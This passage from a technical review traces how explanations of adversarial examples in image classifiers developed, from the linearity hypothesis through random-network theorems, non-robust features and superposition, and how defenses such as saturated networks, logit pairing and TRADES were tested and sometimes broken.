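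The location of the perturbation also mattered. Luo and colleagues used ImageNet's boxes around labelled objects to keep only the part of a perturbation inside the box or only the part outside it. The part on the object lowered AlexNet's accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the background part than with the object part. They saw the same pattern with FGSM, which changes pixels all over the image, so the gap doesn't seem to come only from the fact that one of their other attacks concentrates its changes on the object.

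They proposed that a network is locally linear in regions where it recognises an object and may be nonlinear elsewhere. ReLU units may explain this, because a unit passes changes through linearly only while it is on, and a recognised object switches many units on. A growing perturbation switches some of them off, and its effect levels off.

This revision keeps linearity as the cause of adversarial examples but limits it to the neighbourhood of an image. It weakens the 2014 explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because all networks resemble one linear classifier. Luo and colleagues measured how often the true class was among a network's five highest-scoring guesses, using perturbations that were at most slightly visible. This accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% under perturbations made for the same network, but in the worst case was between 40% and 60% under perturbations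 made for another network. Perturbations therefore transferred to some extent, but much less than earlier work on MNIST had suggested.

### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its pieces, so we can count exactly how many pieces an attack crosses. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm, ExactLine, to do this. Along a straight line through input space, the input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate. If it is 2 at one end and −3 at the other, it reaches zero 40% of the way along, and a new piece starts there. ExactLine collects these crossings, sorts them, and repeats the calculation for the next layer within each segment. It often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

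Sotoudeh and Thakur interpreted the linear explanation as assuming that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear piece of the network. They chose images for which FGSM changed the predicted class, then counted the pieces between the original and adversarial versions and divided by the distance to get a density. For one photograph of a bird, the density was 213 along the FGSM direction and 129 along a random direction, so the path to the adversarial image crossed many pieces before the predicted class changed.

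They repeated the count for networks trained in three ways. Besides ordinary and PGD training, they used DiffAI, which trains a network on a guaranteed bound on its behaviour over a whole region around each image. The table gives the median ratios between densities of linear pieces:

| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM direction to random direction, ordinary network | 1.36 | 1.78 |
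| FGSM direction to random direction, PGD-trained network | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| FGSM direction to random direction, DiffAI network | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary to PGD-trained network, FGSM direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary to DiffAI network, FGSM direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |

On an ordinary network, the FGSM direction typically crossed more linear pieces than a random direction, though it crossed slightly fewer for about a quarter of MNIST images. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually nonlinear directions and that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

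The number of linear pieces is a poor measure of nonlinearity, because a function that bends slightly a hundred times can stay closer to a straight line than one that bends sharply once. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the linear explanation doesn't require the path to stay within a single piece, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every piece along the path, weighting each piece by its length. The gradients differed by over 250% on average. They concluded that the tangent plane at the image could not approximate the network well along the path, and took this as further evidence against the linear explanation.

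FGSM does not need the tangent plane to be accurate, however. The change in the loss along the attack is

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) = \int_0^1 \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x+t\delta)\,dt$$

The attack raises the loss as long as the dot product of the perturbation and the gradient is positive on average along the path. The gradient can change a great deal without violating this condition. Suppose that all its entries are the same size at the original image, and that further along the path they are three times as large but 40% have changed sign. The gradient has then changed by almost 300% of its original length. Yet the perturbation still matches 60% of the signs, so the loss rises at $(0.6-0.4)\times 3 = 0.6$ times the rate that the Taylor expansion predicts. On a CIFAR-10 image, this is about eleven times the standard deviation of the rate for a random step of the same size from that point.

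A reversed gradient could also produce a figure of 250%, so the figure alone doesn't establish whether the attack direction remained useful. It did, at least on average, because FGSM had changed the predicted class of every selected image. If the comparison used gradients of the loss, even an exactly linear classifier could exceed 250%. In the earlier logistic regression example, where a perturbation lowers the margin from 5 to −5, the average slope of the loss along the path is about 75 times its slope at the start.

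Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements therefore rule out a strict version of the linear explanation, in which the network is linear between an image and its adversarial example, or close enough to linear for the gradient to predict the outcome accurately. A weaker version survives, in which the network's response is regular enough for the gradient at the image to point towards higher loss over the whole step. This is closer to the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues, which was only that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". But the weaker version can also be false, as it was for the ImageNet network trained with single-step attacks, where a random first step worked better than a step along the gradient.

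The comparison between networks is harder to reconcile with the 2014 view. If linearity made networks vulnerable, robust networks should be less linear, but the DiffAI networks had around a third as many pieces as ordinary ones along the same kind of path. Sotoudeh and Thakur reported up to fivefold differences, which matches the most extreme quarter of their CIFAR-10 results for DiffAI. PGD training had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the PGD-trained network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both. DiffAI may remove pieces directly, because its bounds are tighter when fewer units switch on or off near an image.

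### Making a network less linear on purpose

If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, making them strongly nonlinear should protect them. Nayebi and Ganguli tried this, inspired by the branches of biological neurons, which often respond more like switches than like sums. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every unit towards the flat part of its response curve:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

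Here $h_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ is zero where the unit's response is flat. For a ReLU, $\phi_c$ is the positive part of the input, so the penalty pushes units towards being off. For a sigmoid, $\phi_c$ is the slope of the curve, which is close to zero when the output is near 0 or 1. They increased $\lambda$ gradually during training because the networks did not train well otherwise.

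On MNIST, with a radius of 0.25, the resulting saturated networks seemed more robust than networks trained on FGSM examples:

| Training | Sigmoid network, clean / FGSM | ReLU network, clean / FGSM | Convolutional network, clean / FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.4% | 99.4% / 5.6% |
| FGSM | 92.3% / 81.7% | 92.3% / 91.0% | 99.3% / 83.8% |
| Saturated | 97.0% / 94.4% | 95.2% / 94.6% | 99.3% / 98.5% |

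Nayebi and Ganguli also ran iterative attacks that tried to turn a digit into a chosen other digit. These usually fooled an ordinary network within ten steps. On a saturated network, some attacks still failed after 30 million steps, and L-BFGS failed in most cases after 1,000 steps. When they moved gradually from one digit to another, the saturated network's output stayed flat for long distances and then changed abruptly. They thought this flatness made it hard for gradient-based attacks to find a path to the target digit.

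Gradient masking would also produce flatness that stops an attack from finding adversarial examples. Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, reproduced the saturated networks and examined their gradients. In the sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left both the images and the network's classifications of them unchanged. On the images with a nonzero gradient, the attack succeeded 62% of the time.

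The zeros came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A sigmoid unit with an input of 20 outputs a value about two parts in a billion below 1. The 32-bit numbers common in deep learning cannot represent a value so close to 1, so the computer stores the output as 1 and calculates a slope of zero. If the attacker divides the input by four, the output is 0.993 and the slope is 0.007, which is large enough for backpropagation to use.

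Brendel and Bethge used this trick to attack the networks. They reduced the steepness of the sigmoids only while computing the gradient, took an ordinary FGSM step, and tested the result on the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer instead. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

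A single linear step fooled networks designed to be highly nonlinear when the attacker computed the step on a smoother copy. Logistic regression shows how this can happen. Multiplying every weight and the constant term by 100 makes the loss almost perfectly flat around correctly classified images and very steep near the boundary. It does not move the boundary, so the same adversarial examples still fool the model. Saturation seems to have had much the same effect on the reproduced networks, making their response less linear without moving the boundary far enough from the images to stop the attack.

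Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. Their result also concerns only one way of making a network nonlinear, so it does not rule out a network whose output is flat around each image because the decision boundary really is far away.

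## What have later theories kept of the linear explanation?

The weaker version of the linear explanation requires the gradient at an image to point towards higher loss over the whole attack step. Experiments on trained networks gave mixed results on this, but from 2020 several groups proved it for networks with random weights. Other researchers looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the geometry of the data, the solutions that training tends to find, or the features that networks learn. These theories differ on whether linearity makes networks vulnerable or only makes them easy to attack.

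### Networks with random weights

A network's weights are random before training, so mathematicians can study it with probability theory. In the usual model, the sign of the network's single output $f(x)$ gives the class, and an adversarial example is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign. The theorems limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of its max norm.

If a linear function $f(x)=w^\top x$ has a random weight vector $w$ of length 1, an input with $d$ values of typical size 1 is nearly perpendicular to $w$. The terms of the sum mostly cancel, so the output is only about 1 in size, although the input has length about $\sqrt{d}$. A step of about length 1, along $w$ or against it, therefore flips the sign of the output. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so this step is about 2% of the image's length. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial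 Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, describe this as the key fact behind their theorems.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input and most choices of weights, an attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere near the input, but not that it keeps its direction, so it does not cover a single-step attack.

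### Why one step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved the single-step result for networks with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \psi(w_\ell^\top x)$$

Here $k$ is the number of hidden units and $\psi$ is their response curve. Each $w_\ell$ is a random vector of length about 1, each $a_\ell$ is +1 or −1 at random, and the input again has length $\sqrt{d}$.

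The output of such a network is small. The network adds up $k$ terms with random signs and divides the sum by $\sqrt{k}$, so the typical size of the output does not depend on the number of units or pixels. For ReLUs, the output's standard deviation is about 0.71.

The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the sum of the vectors $w_\ell$, each multiplied by its sign $a_\ell$ and by the slope of that unit's response curve at its current input, all divided by $\sqrt{k}$. With ReLUs, the slope is 1 for about half the units and 0 for the rest, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71. If the network were exactly linear, the distance to a sign change would be $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. A step of length 2, which is less than 4% of the length of a CIFAR-10 input, would then flip the sign about 95% of the time.

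We must still show that the gradient hardly changes along the way. For a smooth response curve, this depends on the second derivatives of $f$. In any fixed direction, each $w_\ell$ has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the second derivative depends on the square of that component. The random signs keep the sum from growing with the number of units, so the second derivative in that direction is about $1/d$. In the most sharply curved direction, it can be larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the gradient by at most about $\|\delta\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is small compared with 0.71 unless $\delta$ is nearly as long as the input.

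To combine these facts, let $\delta = \eta\,\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ be the step that would change the output by exactly $\eta$ if the network were linear. The error of this prediction satisfies

$$\big|f(x+\delta)-(f(x)+\eta)\big| \;\le\; |\eta| \max_{\|\delta'\|\le\|\delta\|} \frac{\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta')\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

Bubeck and colleagues choose $\eta$ with the opposite sign to the output and at least ten times its size, and show that the fraction on the right is at most a tenth. The output therefore moves by at least $0.9|\eta|$, which is more than the $0.1|\eta|$ that would be enough to reach zero.

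A ReLU has no useful second derivative, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the number of units that switch on or off during the step. In a random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, a step of length 2 in a random direction switches about 115 units, so it crosses more than a hundred linear pieces. But these are only about 1% of the units, and the gradient changes by roughly 15% of its length. The function can therefore stay close to linear along a path that crosses many linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that paths cross many pieces in trained networks too.

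The same direction can work for every input. A ReLU returns half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, so a random ReLU network contains a linear classifier with weights proportional to $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along this sum, which does not depend on the input, also flips the sign of the network's output. They regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

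### Conditions on width and depth

With smooth units, the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues covers networks whose number of hidden units is less than exponential in the number of inputs, $d$. With ReLUs, the number of hidden units must be between about $d\log^2 d$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. In their experiments with one hidden layer, a step along the gradient flipped the sign of the output for every sample once the network had more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger.

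Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is all a gradient attack needs. Bubeck and colleagues had proved near-linearity in every direction around the input. Montanari and Wu's result also allows much less regular activation functions, so the near-linearity does not simply follow from smooth activations.

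Bartlett and colleagues proved the single-step result for ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. Layer widths can vary greatly, as long as the narrowest layer is not too narrow. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also showed that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu point out that this is a rather special case, because such a network gives every input the same label. They expect a very deep random network that uses both labels to still have adversarial examples, but its output would vary more roughly, so a single gradient step would be less likely to find them.

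All these theorems concern fully connected networks, but image classifiers usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the single-step result to random convolutional networks. Because weight sharing leaves much less randomness to work with, Daniely and Mehalel split the input into frequency components, which a convolution treats separately, and bounded how much a random layer can stretch each one. Their proof requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth units. They conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs.

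### What random weights leave out

A random network has learned nothing, so a perturbation that changes its output does not turn a correct label into a wrong one. Its output is small because its weights are nearly perpendicular to the input. Training aligns the weights with the data and increases the margins. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier was just as linear, but its weights were so well aligned with its images that no small perturbation could change the label. In a random network, near-linearity does cause the vulnerability, but only because the output is also small compared with the gradient.

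The theorems also do not explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two independent random networks have nearly perpendicular gradients, so a small step that flips the sign of one network's output usually has little effect on the other's.

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on trained networks with two to eight layers, which classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They rescaled the digits to a length of 28, which makes $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1, and gradient descent found adversarial examples for most of them at a distance of a few units. This distance agrees with the theory, but the attack took many steps, so the result provides little evidence that the trained networks were linear. Networks trained on single-step attacks can violate the proof's last condition, because their gradients change sharply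 close to the image.

### High-dimensional geometry

Other theorems derive adversarial examples from the distribution of the inputs, using isoperimetric inequalities, which relate the size of a region to the amount of space close to it. In high dimensions, if a classifier assigns a reasonable share of inputs to each class, nearly every input may lie close to one assigned to another class.

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a classifier assigns 1% of these inputs to some class, then at least 95% of all inputs lie within a distance of 4 of that class, although a typical input has length 55. This holds whatever shape the class has, so such adversarial examples exist whether or not the classifier is linear. Among all regions that contain 1% of the inputs, one with a flat boundary has the fewest inputs close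 to it, so for this distribution a linear classifier is as robust as any classifier with the same class sizes can be.

Daniely and Schacham object that these theorems apply to any classifier, whereas adversarial examples are puzzling because people do the same task without being fooled. The most interesting cases are therefore the ones where a robust classifier exists. Their own theorem covers such cases, because it holds for every distribution of inputs and derives the vulnerability from the network. Real photographs also may not resemble normally distributed noise.

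Isoperimetry also doesn't show how to find the nearby input. The gradient could point in a useless direction even if a class boundary were very close. Montanari and Wu note that the argument explains why adversarial examples are common but not why FGSM finds them so easily. Explaining that still requires something like near-linearity, at least in the direction of the attack.

### Robust solutions that training passes over

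Even when a robust network exists, gradient descent may not find it. Suppose a training set has 100 images with 10,000 pixel values each. Each image has length 100 and is perpendicular to all the others, and each has a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1. The linear classifier with the widest margin (and no constant term) is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{100} y_i\, x_i^\top x$$

The model gives the correct output of 1 or −1 on every training image. But its weights combine all 100 images, so an attacker can shift an input along all of them at once, with each shift changing the output a little. A perturbation of length 10 is enough to reach the decision boundary.

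A network with one ReLU for each training image gives the same outputs on these images:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} 2y_i \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{x_i^\top x}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Each unit no longer responds to inputs that overlap only slightly with its own image, so small overlaps no longer add up. No perturbation shorter than 50 changes the label of any training image.

Gradient descent tends to favour networks that fit the data with small weights. Two ReLUs can represent the linear classifier with squared weights that add up to only 0.4, compared with about 200 for the network with thresholds. Gradient descent therefore tends to favour the linear classifier, which is five times easier to attack.

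*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) analyses this preference in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. According to Montanari and Wu's summary, the trained network is vulnerable if it perfectly classifies a training set of at most about $\sqrt{d}$ images. One part of the proof considers the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. If the images overlap little enough, moving along this sum raises the input to every hidden unit that favours the positive class and lowers it for every unit that favours the negative class. The same direction defeats the linear classifier in the example. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) treats the preference as a trade-off between generalisation and robustness.

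On this account, training causes the vulnerability by arriving at a solution that adds up small signals much as a linear classifier does. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected something similar in 2014, noting that ReLU networks can represent robust functions but that ordinary training does not select for them. However, the condition on the number of images is severe, since $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and the dataset has 50,000 training images.

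### Useful patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can change. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy can improve by using that texture, even if people never notice it.

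They tested the idea by training a network on images whose labels look wrong to a person. They used an adversarial attack to make a trained network misclassify each image, such as a dog as a cat, and then labelled the altered image with that wrong class. A second network trained on these images still learned to classify unchanged images correctly, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about what real cats and dogs look like.

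Non-robust features also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar images learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that adds cat texture to a photograph of a dog can fool all of them. This explanation does not assume that the networks respond linearly.

But we would also expect this result from a linear classifier. In the 2014 experiment with handwritten 3s and 7s, the FGSM perturbation was the pattern of signs of the weights. If this pattern were added to digits with one label and subtracted from digits with the other, a new classifier trained on them would learn similar weights, which do separate real 3s from 7s. Montanari and Wu observe that non-robust features are compatible with near-linearity. In this theory the features cause adversarial examples, but near-linearity can still explain why one gradient is enough to find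 those features.

### Features that share directions

Two proposals from 2025 locate the cause in the way networks store features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often describe the activations of a hidden layer as a sum of feature directions. Each direction $v_i$ is multiplied by $a_i$, the strength with which feature $i$ is present. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from any given input, it can store many more by letting their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. The network reads feature $j$ by projecting the activations $h$ onto its direction, assumed here to have length 1:

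$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

The last sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are present at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features that all push the reading in the same direction. The linear explanation of 2014 relies on the same kind of weighted sum, over pixels instead of features.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on 30 small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them, varying how often each feature was present. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input generally damaged the reconstruction more. However, vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. In one comparison, the average interference in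 an ordinary network was twice that in a robust one.

Making features rarer changes the data as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller than it is. The toy networks also reconstruct their input instead of classifying it.

Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the ImageNet classifier ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, as expected if their features overlapped less. This supports an effect of robustness on superposition, but it does not support the theory's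 claim that superposition affects robustness.

They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. Unchanged images activated 126 on average, PGD images 351 and FGSM images 128. The PGD figure fits the theory well, but the FGSM figure fits less well unless the interference that FGSM exploits arises mainly in earlier layers, where FGSM activated more extra features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which the true class is always known. Each input contains a few numbers for each class, and the true class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. They trained linear networks to find it, after forcing the input through a hidden layer with fewer units than there are classes. To turn class $j$ into class $k$, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length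 is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ contains the weights into the hidden layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula closely, with an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. That was almost guaranteed, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

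The control experiment, which provides stronger evidence, used a hidden layer with as many units as there were classes. The network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed at every radius. Any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the true class. Both networks were linear, so linearity alone cannot have caused the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues write that "linearity enables gradient-based attacks", while superposition determines which directions are sensitive.

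Their transfer experiment also refines the 2014 explanation, which held that models trained on similar data end up with similar weights. The networks had seven classes and two hidden units, and were trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data made certain pairs of classes appear together, 33% transferred. When the correlations fixed the order of all seven classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Two linear models can therefore solve the same task accurately without sharing adversarial examples, and they share more when the data constrain their weights more tightly.

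Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10. They tested whether overlaps between the class directions in the last layer predicted how an attack would affect the logits of untargeted classes. The average correlation was 0.89 with two units before the last layer and 0.16 with ten. The high correlation is partly a result of the architecture, because with only two units all ten logits depend on the same two numbers. The two-unit networks were also poor classifiers, with a clean accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit networks.

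In the most ordinary of these networks, with light weight decay and no narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14, so overlaps in the last layer explained little about attacks. Superposition in earlier layers might explain more, but testing this would require knowing which features those layers store. Heavier weight decay made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. From this, Stevinson and colleagues infer that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. In the earlier test on LeNet, however, attackers needed larger perturbations when weight decay was heavier. These results may be compatible, because the correlation describes which classes an attack affects, not how large the attack has to be.

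## Which penalties replaced the single-step term?

Single-step training failed because the FGSM term measures the loss at only one perturbed image, and a network can lower that loss by making the single step miss nearby images where the loss is higher. Among the later penalties, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES compare the network's outputs on a clean image and an attacked version of it, while CURE and Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalise departures from linearity in the loss around the clean image. In their survey, Bai and colleagues group logit pairing, TRADES and LLR with the original FGSM term as "adversarial regularization".

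### Adversarial logit pairing

Ordinary adversarial training gives an image and its adversarial version the same label. Nothing in the objective reflects that the two are more alike than two different images of the same class. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added this information with a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\text{adv}})\big\|_2^2$$

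Here $m$ is the number of clean images in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They added this term to the usual loss on both the clean and attacked images. On ImageNet, they made the attacked images by using PGD to push each clean image towards a chosen wrong class.

The tests of logit pairing used radius 16/255, where Kurakin and colleagues' single-step training had failed. Under the strongest white-box attack tested, an ordinary Inception v3 network had an accuracy of 0.7%, the earlier single-step network 1.5%, and a network trained on a mixture of clean and PGD images 3.9%. Logit pairing raised accuracy to 27.9%. All the attacks aimed at a particular wrong class and took at most ten steps.

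In one of their control experiments, *clean* logit pairing, they paired random unattacked images, usually from different classes, and penalised the distance between the two images' logits. To their surprise, this produced high accuracy under attack on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers. There is no obvious reason why pulling the logits of a 3 towards those of a 7 should move the decision boundary away from either digit, so gradient masking was a plausible explanation. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) later argued for this explanation.

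Four months after the ImageNet result, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the networks that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code significantly lowered accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the attacker's chosen class. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

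Logit pairing had made the attack slower without making the network robust. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes lower and bumpier nearby than in an ordinary network. Gradient ascent needed more steps to cross this region, but it still reached an adversarial example. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% therefore remained untested, though the results on the released networks give little reason to trust it. Bai and colleagues still list the figure in their results table, although their text describes the original method as not useful.

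Engstrom and colleagues criticised two features of the objective. It includes the loss on clean images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked ones, and it uses attacks aimed at a single wrong class, which are not the worst case. The clean loss is unlikely to be the main problem, because TRADES includes it too and has held up much better. A more basic weakness is that the penalty depends on the image the attack finds. If the network can weaken the attack, the two sets of logits stay close and the penalty stays small, as in single-step training.

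### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived their penalty by splitting a network's errors under attack into two groups. Take a classifier with two classes, in which the sign of a score $f(x)$ gives the prediction and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs for which some point $x'$ in the ball has the wrong sign. There are two ways this can happen:

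- The classifier already gets $x$ wrong, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. The share of such inputs is the natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$.
- The classifier gets $x$ right, but the decision boundary passes within $\epsilon$ of it, so some $x'$ lies on the other side. The share of such inputs is the boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$.

No input belongs to both groups, and every robust error belongs to one of them, so

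$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within $\epsilon$ of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

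To find out whether a boundary passes close to $x$, we only have to compare the predictions at $x$ and $x'$, without using the label. Neither error has a useful gradient, because each counts mistakes, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\ell(x) + \beta \max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} D\big[\,p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\,\big]$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalises the largest change in the predicted probabilities that the attack can cause, and $\beta$ sets its weight. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). Zhang and colleagues use a cross-entropy instead and write the weight as $1/\lambda$. If the clean prediction is the target, the two versions differ only by the entropy of that prediction. The perturbation does not affect this entropy,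 so the worst perturbation is the same for both.

For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that an objective of this form bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error, and that the bound is tight in the worst case. The multi-class version is a heuristic extension.

The TRADES penalty is almost the same as the one in virtual adversarial training, but TRADES searches for the perturbation with several steps of PGD (ten on CIFAR-10) instead of a single step. As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the original image, so TRADES first adds tiny random noise.

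The weight $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with a range of weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
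| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight $\beta$ grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 gains 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 1 to 5 gains only 6 points and loses 5. On MNIST, an easier task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

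A wide network trained with TRADES at a weight of 6 had 56.6% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had 47.0% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps, the robust accuracy of TRADES fell by only 0.2 points, whereas the logit-paired networks had failed this kind of test. A method based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

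Running more steps of the same attack cannot rule out every kind of masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) raises the concern that measurements can overstate the robustness of TRADES. Measured robustness also depends heavily on the choice of attack. Bai and colleagues list an accuracy of 84.0% for TRADES under an attack other than PGD, but the same network scored 49.1% under PGD.

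Another weakness, which Bai and colleagues describe, is that the penalty pulls the two predictions together even when the clean prediction is wrong, and so encourages a stable mistake. A later method, MART, gives more weight to images where the network assigns the true class a low probability.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

TRADES still needs a multi-step attack for every batch. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) instead studied how adversarial training changes the loss surface, hoping to produce the same change directly. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained normally on CIFAR-10 or the SVHN house-number dataset, trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, and measured the curvature of the loss before and after this extra training.

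Curvature is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The eigenvalues of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, give the curvature along different directions. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 eigenvalues, and only a few were large. Adversarial training greatly reduced these, which brought the loss surface around the images closer to a plane.

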